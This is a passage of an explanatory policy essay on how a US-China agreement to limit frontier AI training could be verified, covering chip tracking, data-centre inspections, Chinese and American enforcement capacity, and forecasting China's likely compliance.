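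In the stag hunt example, a country that cheats does worse than it would under mutual restraint, even if it is never caught, so checks serve to reassure each side that the other is complying. In one version, China needs to be about 69 percent sure of American restraint before it cooperates. If it starts out 50 percent sure, and inspectors who would catch 60 percent of cheats find nothing, it should then be about 71 percent sure, which is just enough.

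A country that wanted to cheat would choose the method least likely to be detected, so Baker and colleagues conclude that the overall chance of detection is roughly the chance of detecting that method. If monitors had a 90 percent chance of noticing a forbidden training run in a declared data centre but only a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden data centre, a Chinese government that wanted to cheat would use a hidden one, and a 30 percent chance of being caught would not deter it.

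### What each method would reveal

Monitors would need to confirm that declared training runs happened as the developer described, that those runs obeyed the rules, that declared data centres did nothing else, and that there were no hidden data centres. The table compares the main methods.

| Method | What it could show | Does it need China's consent? | What secrets it could expose | How ready is it? |
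|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and spying | Large data centres, and perhaps secret plans | No | Whatever the spies find | In use, but weak against small or disguised sites |
| Tracking chips | Who owns chips and where they are | Yes inside China, but not for foreign makers' sales records | Where China's computing power is | Feasible for new foreign chips, harder for Chinese ones |
| Data centre inspections | Whether declared chips are there and working | Yes | Site layouts and some commercial secrets | Ready, but labour-intensive |
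| Network taps and power sensors | Whether chips did only what the developer declared | Yes | Models, code and data, unless the analysis is sealed off | Pilot projects |
| Security features in chips | A detailed record of each chip's work | Yes | The same, and possibly a way to disable the chips | Not secure enough |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and tampering | Yes, for a formal programme | Anything employees know | Ready to start, but nobody knows how well it would work |

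### Finding hidden data centres

Satellites can look for data centres without anyone's permission, but *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how detection gets harder as sites shrink. A data centre with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. One image-recognition program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container.

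These estimates assume nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government disguised one, Koopmanschap and Barten think monitors could not rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the upper end would be hard to conceal.

Ownership records help limit what could be hidden. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work would leave about a million chips worldwide unaccounted for, which is still enough for several large secret projects.

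How much this matters depends on the agreement's ceiling. An H100 does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second during training. At that rate, 10,000 of them would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft agreement, in about three days. They would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the ceiling in *A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI. A high ceiling is much easier to police, but it allows much more powerful models.

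Scher and colleagues deal with this problem by proposing a rule that would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. A cluster that size would take about five years to reach MIRI's ceiling. Satellites couldn't detect 17 H100s in an office basement, so the plan relies on knowing where chips go after they leave the factory.

Satellites, ownership records and spies together would probably give better than a 58 percent chance of finding a secret site with 100,000 H100s. For a site with 1,000 H100s, the chance is probably well below 58 percent.

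### How Chinese chips change the task

Tracking new chips is feasible because few companies can make the best ones. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, three companies make the high-speed memory, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors. If these companies shared their records, monitors could follow most new chips without visiting China.

Those records will show less as China makes more of its own chips. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported that the two companies were set to dominate China's market for AI servers. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expected an even more complete shift away from foreign chips. Huawei's next AI chip, the Ascend 960, is due to go on sale in 2027, though The Straits Times' *Huawei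 set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) noted that Huawei's chips still trail Nvidia's best.

Monitors would then have to count chips at Chinese factories, which they could do only with Beijing's consent. They would probably know which factories to visit, since Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret plant for frontier AI chips is currently infeasible. But Chinese officials would worry that inspectors might learn how the plants work and help Washington target its next export controls. The longer an agreement takes, the more existing Chinese chips monitors will have to trace.

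Domestic production also makes it harder to build checks into the chips. Washington could require Nvidia to add security features to the chips it sells, but would have little reason to trust the same features in a chip designed by Huawei. Beijing has similar worries about American chips. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied there were any.

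### Checking data centres from the inside

Inspectors could start visiting declared data centres almost immediately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't monitor a site continuously.

A determined cheat can also fool inspectors. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server company Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to the indictment, they had already shipped the real servers when inspectors came, so they set out dummies with copied labels and serial numbers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends that inspectors check that the machines actually run and look for tampered labels.

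Avellar and Grunewald also describe methods that governments could introduce within about a year. In one, a trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves the chip is nearby. In another, monitors pick chips at random and ask the owner to send them back at short notice. Both methods help locate chips, but neither shows whether a company is using them to train a forbidden model.

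For that, inspectors could check the training itself:

1. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the code and data.
2. Inspectors pick a stretch of the training at random and repeat it on chips that both sides trust.
3. They compare the result with the developer's next saved copy.
4. Power meters and devices that read traffic between chips show whether the data centre did any other large jobs.

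Inspections would expose a company's most valuable secrets unless the two sides protected them. Baker and colleagues suggest a building in which inspectors control the computers and the inspected country controls what leaves. American inspectors could run their tests on a Chinese model there but take away only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail".

Engineers still have to solve several problems before this works. A developer might fake a training record convincingly enough to pass a spot check, and power meters give only a rough measure of what chips are doing. Precise monitoring might also need a sensor on every chip, which would mean making and installing millions.

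Two companies are testing parts of such a system. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot by the hardware company Amodo, which combines network taps with repeated calculations on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The startup Lucid Computing is letting a government-funded team attack its equipment and publish the results, including failures. Amodo has a business interest in saying that verification is possible, so the attacks on Lucid's equipment may provide better evidence.

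Security features inside the chips could give the most precise record, but they would be the hardest to trust, because researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security of leading chips. If monitors found a flaw that software could not fix, they might have to replace the chips. Baker and colleagues' figures imply that replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, asked the US government to help develop the means to slow AI down (Nolan, 2026). They said the necessary tools did not yet exist (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

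Chinese and Western researchers are also working on the problem together. In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) set out ways for the two countries to turn safety promises into claims each could check. The researchers don't speak for their governments, and they acknowledge some of the methods are much more mature than others. Still, the paper shows that Chinese scholars can publicly discuss letting others verify China's AI.

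### Relying on people to reveal a secret

Large AI projects involve many people who might reveal what they know. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Inspectors would need no new technology to interview such people separately and look for contradictions, or to offer them a confidential way to report a breach.

But a government that planned to cheat would choose a small, loyal team and watch it closely. It will also need fewer people as AI does more of the programming. Whistleblowers would face particular danger in China, where a 2023 revision of the counter-espionage law made it illegal to pass more kinds of documents and data to foreigners. Employees' silence would be weak evidence of compliance unless they had a legal right to speak to foreign inspectors.

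A ban on AI research would depend heavily on people, because a small team can develop a better training method without a huge data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such a ban, including ways to find covert projects and monitor high-risk organisations. It ranks them by informal judgements of costs and benefits, so the rankings don't show that any combination would reach the 58 percent threshold.

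The promise on military AI that Bessent described would also be hard to check because, after inspectors saw a command system that required an officer's approval, a software update could remove that step.

### Whether Beijing could make its companies and provinces comply

ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* proposes delaying superintelligence for 20 years. Each country would license large models and ban AI that improves other AI or can escape its developers' control. A critique that examines the incentives of Chinese officials and companies challenges four of the plan's assumptions.

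ControlAI assumes that each country can have an independent regulator with the power to stop training runs, prosecute staff and dissolve companies. Chinese regulators don't have that independence. China created an electricity regulator in 2003, but the planning commission kept control of prices, and the government abolished the regulator ten years later. In finance, Ant Group's share sale was halted days after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised financial regulation. An AI regulator under similar political pressure might overlook an under-reported training run, then a rigged safety test, until a company was close to building a forbidden model.

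It would be more realistic to aim for competent regulators who work alongside foreign inspectors. China already has something similar in civil nuclear power, where the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects some facilities and works with Chinese agencies that answer to Party-led ministries.

The plan also relies on local governments, whose officials gain from growth and investment. When China launched a campaign against air pollution in 2013, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect local industry. Officials could protect AI companies in the same way. The speech-recognition company iFlytek is a source of pride in Anhui province, and Guizhou, a poorer province, has built much of its growth strategy around data centres.

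Companies are also supposed to police themselves through internal review boards and compliance staff. This failed badly at Pinduoduo, a Chinese shopping company whose app exploited security flaws in Android phones to collect users' data and interfere with competitors' apps. Nobody inside the company had enough power to stop it. An AI company could get around a limit on training compute by training several models that were each below the limit and combining them, or by letting a finished model use much more computing power on each question, which the limit would not cover.

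At the start, ControlAI pays too little attention to how a country's interests might change after it signs. China has more to lose from cheating while it needs foreign chips. If Huawei caught up with Nvidia, Washington could no longer punish China much by withholding chips. In the earlier example, losing the benefits worth 15 would raise the chance of detection needed to deter cheating from 36 percent back to 58 percent.

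Weak regulators and protective provinces are most dangerous if each country enforces the rules alone, as ControlAI largely intends. MIRI's draft would put foreign inspectors at the data centres, so a local official would have to deceive them as well as Beijing. But a change in China's or America's interests could undermine either plan.

### What happens when Beijing makes something a priority

China's central government can overcome local resistance when its leaders care enough. From 2016 it sent inspection teams to the provinces to enforce its pollution rules, bypassing the local officials who had been hiding emissions. Beijing's average fine-particle level fell from 89.5 micrograms per cubic metre in 2013 to 58 in 2017.

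Cryptocurrency mining is a closer parallel, because it also uses warehouses full of computers and large amounts of electricity. The University of Cambridge estimates that China did about three-quarters of the world's Bitcoin mining in 2019. Beijing ordered a crackdown in May 2021, and by July China's measured share was zero. But by September it was back to about 22 percent, which suggests that many miners had continued in secret. Beijing could apparently shut down the open part of a computing industry within weeks, but had much more trouble stopping operators who hid.

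Frontier AI should be easier to control. Few companies can train the best models, their data centres are large, and many of the companies contain Party committees that could report to Beijing. However, China often enforces rules through short, intense campaigns, and violations may resume once a campaign ends. A training limit would need steady enforcement for years, including in provinces where the local party secretary has reason to protect a data centre because it brings jobs or investment.

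Beijing's power also makes ignorance of a breach a less believable excuse. If an undeclared data centre appeared in Guizhou, American officials would suspect that the central government knew. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report breaches on their own territory. Washington could then treat the site as a local crime if Beijing reported it first, but would have more reason to suspect the state if foreign monitors found it first.

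### Whether Washington could deliver American compliance

China would need to know whether an American president could control American companies. Recent events suggest the US government can act quickly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export control powers to make Anthropic take two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline worldwide. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners, according to Fortune (2026).

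But these actions restricted access to finished models, and the same powers might not let officials stop a company from training one for its own use. The restrictions also provoked opposition in Congress. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, senators warned that companies could not plan if the government might restrict a model without notice and under unpublished rules.

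王 and 胡 (2026) reported for Xinhua, in *白宫与美AI巨头签协议 涉及内外部审查* ("White House and US AI giants sign agreement involving internal and external reviews"), that Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed a document on AI on 29 September. They cited American media as saying that it covered "internal and external" reviews. Even if the companies keep the agreement, it would not by itself let Chinese inspectors into their data centres.

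American agencies might also lack the staff to police a training limit. Avellar and Grunewald report that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, has a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the bureau in 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think this would not fully solve the problem. The Super Micro case, which involved an executive of an American company, suggests the bureau already has trouble keeping track of chips.

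American courts could delay inspections as well. The 1998 US law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention requires a warrant if a site's owner refuses to let inspectors in, and it allows the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. If Congress wrote the same terms into an AI law, the owner of a Californian data centre could keep Chinese inspectors out while its lawyers contested the warrant in court. A careful Chinese negotiator would therefore ask that Congress pass the inspection law before China shut down any of its own training.

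## Combine the evidence into a forecast

An American president deciding whether to offer China an agreement would have mixed evidence. China has agreed to talks and an incident channel, but it broke a promise about commercial hacking and has refused any limit on its nuclear forces. A forecaster can turn this evidence into a probability, which later events may show was too high or too low.

### State a prediction that can fail

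Many predictions about China and AI are too vague to be wrong. On 21 September 2026, *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026) told readers to "expect little agreement" when Trump and Xi met that week. The two governments then announced a dialogue and an incident channel, which some people would call little agreement and others a lot. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) was also right that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, since nobody signed a treaty. *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (Campbell, 2026) was more useful because Campbell separated a sweeping slowdown, which he thought unlikely, from narrower cooperation, which he thought possible.

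A good prediction has a date and a definition that people with opposite views of China would apply the same way. Manifold's *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* (2026) is a play-money betting question on whether the US and Chinese governments will commit to a shared way of testing AI by the end of 2027. Both governments must publish the commitment, and senior officials must endorse it. It must also name the tests or give their technical terms, so a promise to "work toward safety" doesn't count.

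After the deadline, forecasters can grade the prediction with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. A 20 percent forecast scores 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does. One score is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because events with a 20 percent chance happen one time in five, but the average over dozens of predictions shows who forecasts well.

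### Start with a base rate and adjust it

One claim we could forecast is that if the United States offers a shared testing agreement that binds both countries equally, China will sign it and keep it for three years. Keeping it means running the agreed tests on every new frontier model before release, sharing the results, and correcting any serious breach within six months.

The forecast starts with a base rate, the share of similar cases in which China accepted an obligation and kept it. China's record on arms control, ozone, hacking, trade and other promises gives 12 cases. On a strict count, only two qualify, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear test ban. China broadly kept both from the start, though American officials question its compliance with each. A generous count adds three cases in which China complied late or after a ruling: nuclear exports, CFC-11 and trade disputes.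 The base rate is therefore between 17 and 42 percent. A three-year agreement leaves little time for late compliance, so 20 percent is a reasonable starting estimate.

The next step is easier with odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. A 20 percent probability is odds of 1 to 4. For each new piece of evidence, the forecaster multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if China would keep the agreement, divided by its probability if China wouldn't. For example, if a China that would keep the agreement had a 60 percent chance of adopting its present AI rules, and a China that wouldn't had a 30 percent chance, the ratio would be 2. If the two chances were equal, the ratio would be 1 and the rules wouldn't change the forecast.

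The following ratios are illustrative:

- **Domestic AI rules:** 2
- **Leaders' statements:** 1.5
- **Signed talks with Washington:** 2

Multiplying gives 1/4 × 2 × 1.5 × 2 = 1.5. Odds of 1.5 to 1 are a probability of 60 percent.

That is too high if the three signals largely repeat one another. A speech by Xi about losing control of AI gives officials a reason to write rules and negotiators a reason to sign something. Some rules and talks are therefore likely after the speech whether or not China would keep a testing agreement, so they add less evidence once the speech has been counted. If the ratio for all three signals together is 3 instead of 6, the odds are 3 to 4 and the probability is 43 percent.

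The starting point matters as much as the overlap between the signals:

| Starting estimate | If the signals overlap (ratio 3) | If they are independent (ratio 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 40% |
| 20% | 43% | 60% |
| 40% | 67% | 80% |

China's treaty record has no ratio of its own because the base rate already includes it. Lowering the base rate because of broken promises and then applying a low ratio for the same promises would count them twice. Other evidence against cooperation should get a ratio below 1. For example, few Chinese companies publish safety tests. If that were twice as probable in a China that wouldn't keep the agreement as in one that would, the ratio would be 1/2 and the estimate would fall from 43 to 27 percent.

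These figures describe what China would do if it received an offer. The chance that an agreement is reached and lasts also depends on the United States. If there were a 50 percent chance that the United States would make the offer and keep its side of the agreement, the 43 percent would fall to about 21 percent.

### Estimates for three agreements

Nobody has the data to defend a figure as exact as 43 percent, so the actual estimates are better stated in words with fixed meanings. Here "likely" means a chance above two in three, and "unlikely" means a chance below one in five.

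China is likely to use the incident channel for routine messages by the end of 2028 if the United States does too. The recent talks are the best evidence for this. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that chip controls were not part of the discussion when Bessent made the proposal, and China accepted within a week anyway. There is perhaps only an even chance that China would give prompt warning of a serious accident of its own. Beijing's silence in the first weeks of COVID-19 and the crisis call it didn't take in 2023 are better evidence here than its agreement to the channel, because both happened when talking would have been embarrassing.

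The odds of shared testing before release are somewhat below even. China's domestic rules matter most here, because Beijing can only promise tests it is willing to impose on its own companies. It already makes them test chatbots for forbidden content. If it also required tests for dangerous abilities, an agreement with Washington would add little to their burden. A looser exchange of testing methods, which Bessent already plans, is likely.

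A verified training limit is unlikely before 2029. The most important evidence is what Chinese leaders believe about the danger, followed by their refusal to limit nuclear forces while China is behind. Xi's speeches and the incident channel are weak evidence because they required little of China.

A serious American offer should raise that estimate a lot, because Washington would probably make one only after an event that frightened it, and the same event would probably frighten Beijing. Chinese leaders might also accept for other reasons. Scher and colleagues point out that a halt would reduce mass unemployment, misuse and international instability, so a government could support it without believing that AI might escape control. Beijing already worries about job losses, for example.

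### Published forecasts and how far to trust them

In June 2026, 144 forecasters on the website Metaculus estimated a 9 percent chance that the United States and China would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029. The September summit came after that estimate, but nothing announced there limits development.

Metaculus users have been more hopeful about a treaty that merely "controls or monitors AI development". In January 2025, 19 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* gave a 35 percent chance that the US and China would both sign one by 2030, and a 71 percent chance by 2040. In July, the forecasts were only 19 and 40 percent on a nearly identical question, Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024). By August the 2030 forecast was 16 percent, according to Metaculus' *Forecasting AI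 Futures*. Part of the gap may be because a country usually has to ratify a treaty, not just sign it, to become a party. But Trump also took office between the January and July forecasts, and with about 20 forecasters, a few people can change the result.

Small betting markets deserve even less trust. Manifold showed 25 percent for the shared testing commitment, but nobody had placed a bet. An automated forecast on the same page gave 7 percent, but it dates from April 2026, before Trump and Xi agreed to hold AI talks. In March 2026, Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*, on which nine people had bet, gave 23 percent to a halt with serious enforcement by the end of 2033. Metaculus users had given only 25 percent to a treaty by 2035 that might do no more than monitor AI. An enforced halt should be much less likely than such a treaty, so at least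 one of these figures is probably wrong.

Oscar's *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* reported in December 2026 that a panel of professional forecasters from the Swift Centre saw a 19 percent chance that deliberate pacing would delay very advanced AI by at least a year. That estimate covers every kind of slowdown, including voluntary restraint and American rules that don't involve China. If the panel is right, the chance that a US-China agreement causes such a delay must be lower. Amodei called the chances of a joint pause "very low" the same month but said "we should try", according to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). His two statements are consistent, because the downside of making an offer is small compared with the harm an agreement might prevent.

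The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed its members and partner institutes between April and June 2026 and received 362 responses. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports that more than 80 percent expected countries' AI rules to be more fragmented than coherent in 2035. More respondents chose a deal between the United States and China than any other option as the most likely route to a binding multilateral agreement, but that doesn't mean they thought such a deal was likely. More than 70 percent thought a serious AI accident would push governments towards common rules. Of those who gave a location, 84 percent were in North America and 3 percent in East Asia and the Pacific, so the survey mostly reflects American expectations.

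Knowing a lot about a country doesn't necessarily make someone good at predicting what it will do. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 political experts over about two decades. He reported in 2005 that simple rules, such as assuming recent trends would continue, did better on average than the experts. However, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites research showing that "superforecasters", the best performers in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, stayed accurate for several years.

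Crowds can forecast US-China negotiations fairly well when the question is narrow. In June 2025, Good Judgment Open (2025) closed a question about when the two countries would next reach a trade agreement. The crowd had given the correct period, one of four, a 51 percent chance, about twice the 25 percent expected from a blind guess. But the two governments had issued a joint trade statement only a month earlier. They have never agreed to limit AI training, so forecasters have much less evidence for predicting whether they will.

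In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions. One remaining challenge he lists is conditional forecasting, which means estimating how likely one event is if another happens first. Predicting whether China would accept an American offer is an example. If Washington never makes the offer, nobody can score the forecast.

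The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) uses professional forecasters to estimate how likely particular confidence-building measures are to succeed, beginning with those between the United States and China. Officials could use such estimates to decide which measures to propose first.

### Tests to watch until the end of 2028

A forecaster should write down in advance what each result would mean, because unwelcome results are easy to explain away afterwards. One early test will come from Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi agreed to draw up an action plan for US-China relations, according to Xinhua.

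| Test | Result that would raise the estimate | Result that would lower it | Agreement most affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real AI accident in China | Beijing alerts Washington within days | Washington hears of it from victims or the press | Incident channel |
| A dispute over Taiwan or sanctions | AI talks continue | China suspends them, as it did nuclear talks in 2024 | All three |
| The action plan for relations | It includes AI duties with dates | It only repeats that people should control AI | Shared testing |
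| Outside evaluators | A leading Chinese developer lets foreigners test a model before release and publish the results | Regulators forbid companies to share test results abroad | Shared testing |
| Chinese release rules | A regulator delays a leading model because of its dangerous abilities | A leading model fails an official safety test and comes out on schedule | Shared testing |
| Data centre visits | China accepts a trial inspection in return for one in America | China refuses an equal exchange of visits | Training limit |
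| Plans for superintelligence | Xi offers to stop large training runs if the United States does | Beijing pools companies' chips in a national project | Training limit |

If an event would raise an estimate, its absence must lower it, though perhaps only a little. Suppose China has a 50 percent chance of accepting outside evaluators by the end of 2028 if it would keep a testing agreement, and a 10 percent chance if it wouldn't. If it accepts them, the likelihood ratio is 50/10, or 5, and the estimate rises from 43 percent to 79 percent. If it doesn't, the ratio is 50/90 and the estimate falls to 29 percent.

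Silence on the incident channel is harder to interpret, because if no serious accident happens in China before 2029, we can infer almost nothing from the lack of an alert about whether Beijing would have sent one.

### Errors that distort the estimate

People often assume that the other side thinks as they do. The usual sign is a phrase such as "any rational government would", with no Chinese document or decision to support it. Optimists who fear superintelligence may assume that Xi fears it too, and sceptics who expect AI to decide which country dominates the world may assume that he is racing to build it. A better test is whether Beijing has given anything up because of the supposed belief.

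Listing the people who would have to act helps to avoid the mistake of treating China as a single actor, such as by blaming Xi for every breach by a Chinese company or assuming that the army will honour whatever a diplomat promises. An accident report might have to pass from an engineer to a manager, then to a provincial official and a ministry. If each had an 80 percent chance of passing it on promptly, the report would have only about a 41 percent chance of reaching Washington in time, even if Xi wanted it to.

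Forecasters who count signatures as compliance will learn little about whether China kept its agreements. Some of what they count may not even be agreements. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that the 2024 declaration on nuclear weapons was not a formal agreement. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reported an agreement after the Shenzhen meeting, but Xinhua didn't mention it. By contrast, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, looked at compliance with the 2015 hacking deal and noted that Beijing had kept it poorly.

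China's record is so varied that a writer can easily choose cases to fit a conclusion. China looks dependable if you consider only chemical inspections, and lawless if you consider only the South China Sea. A writer whose examples all support the same conclusion has probably left some out.

Many Americans also hold China to a standard that they don't apply to the United States. CNAS expects sceptics to warn that any agreement would constrain the United States more than China. The sceptics may be right, because American journalists and courts can expose breaches that Chinese ones could not. But the table's tests also apply to the United States, including whether it would report an accident at an American company or let Chinese evaluators test an American model.

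Swapping the United States and China is a quick way to find a double standard. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. If Xi had rejected the rules and Trump had asked for coordination, many Americans would have taken it as proof that China would never cooperate. Anyone who dismisses Xi's words as empty should be equally careful not to treat Trump's as a final refusal.
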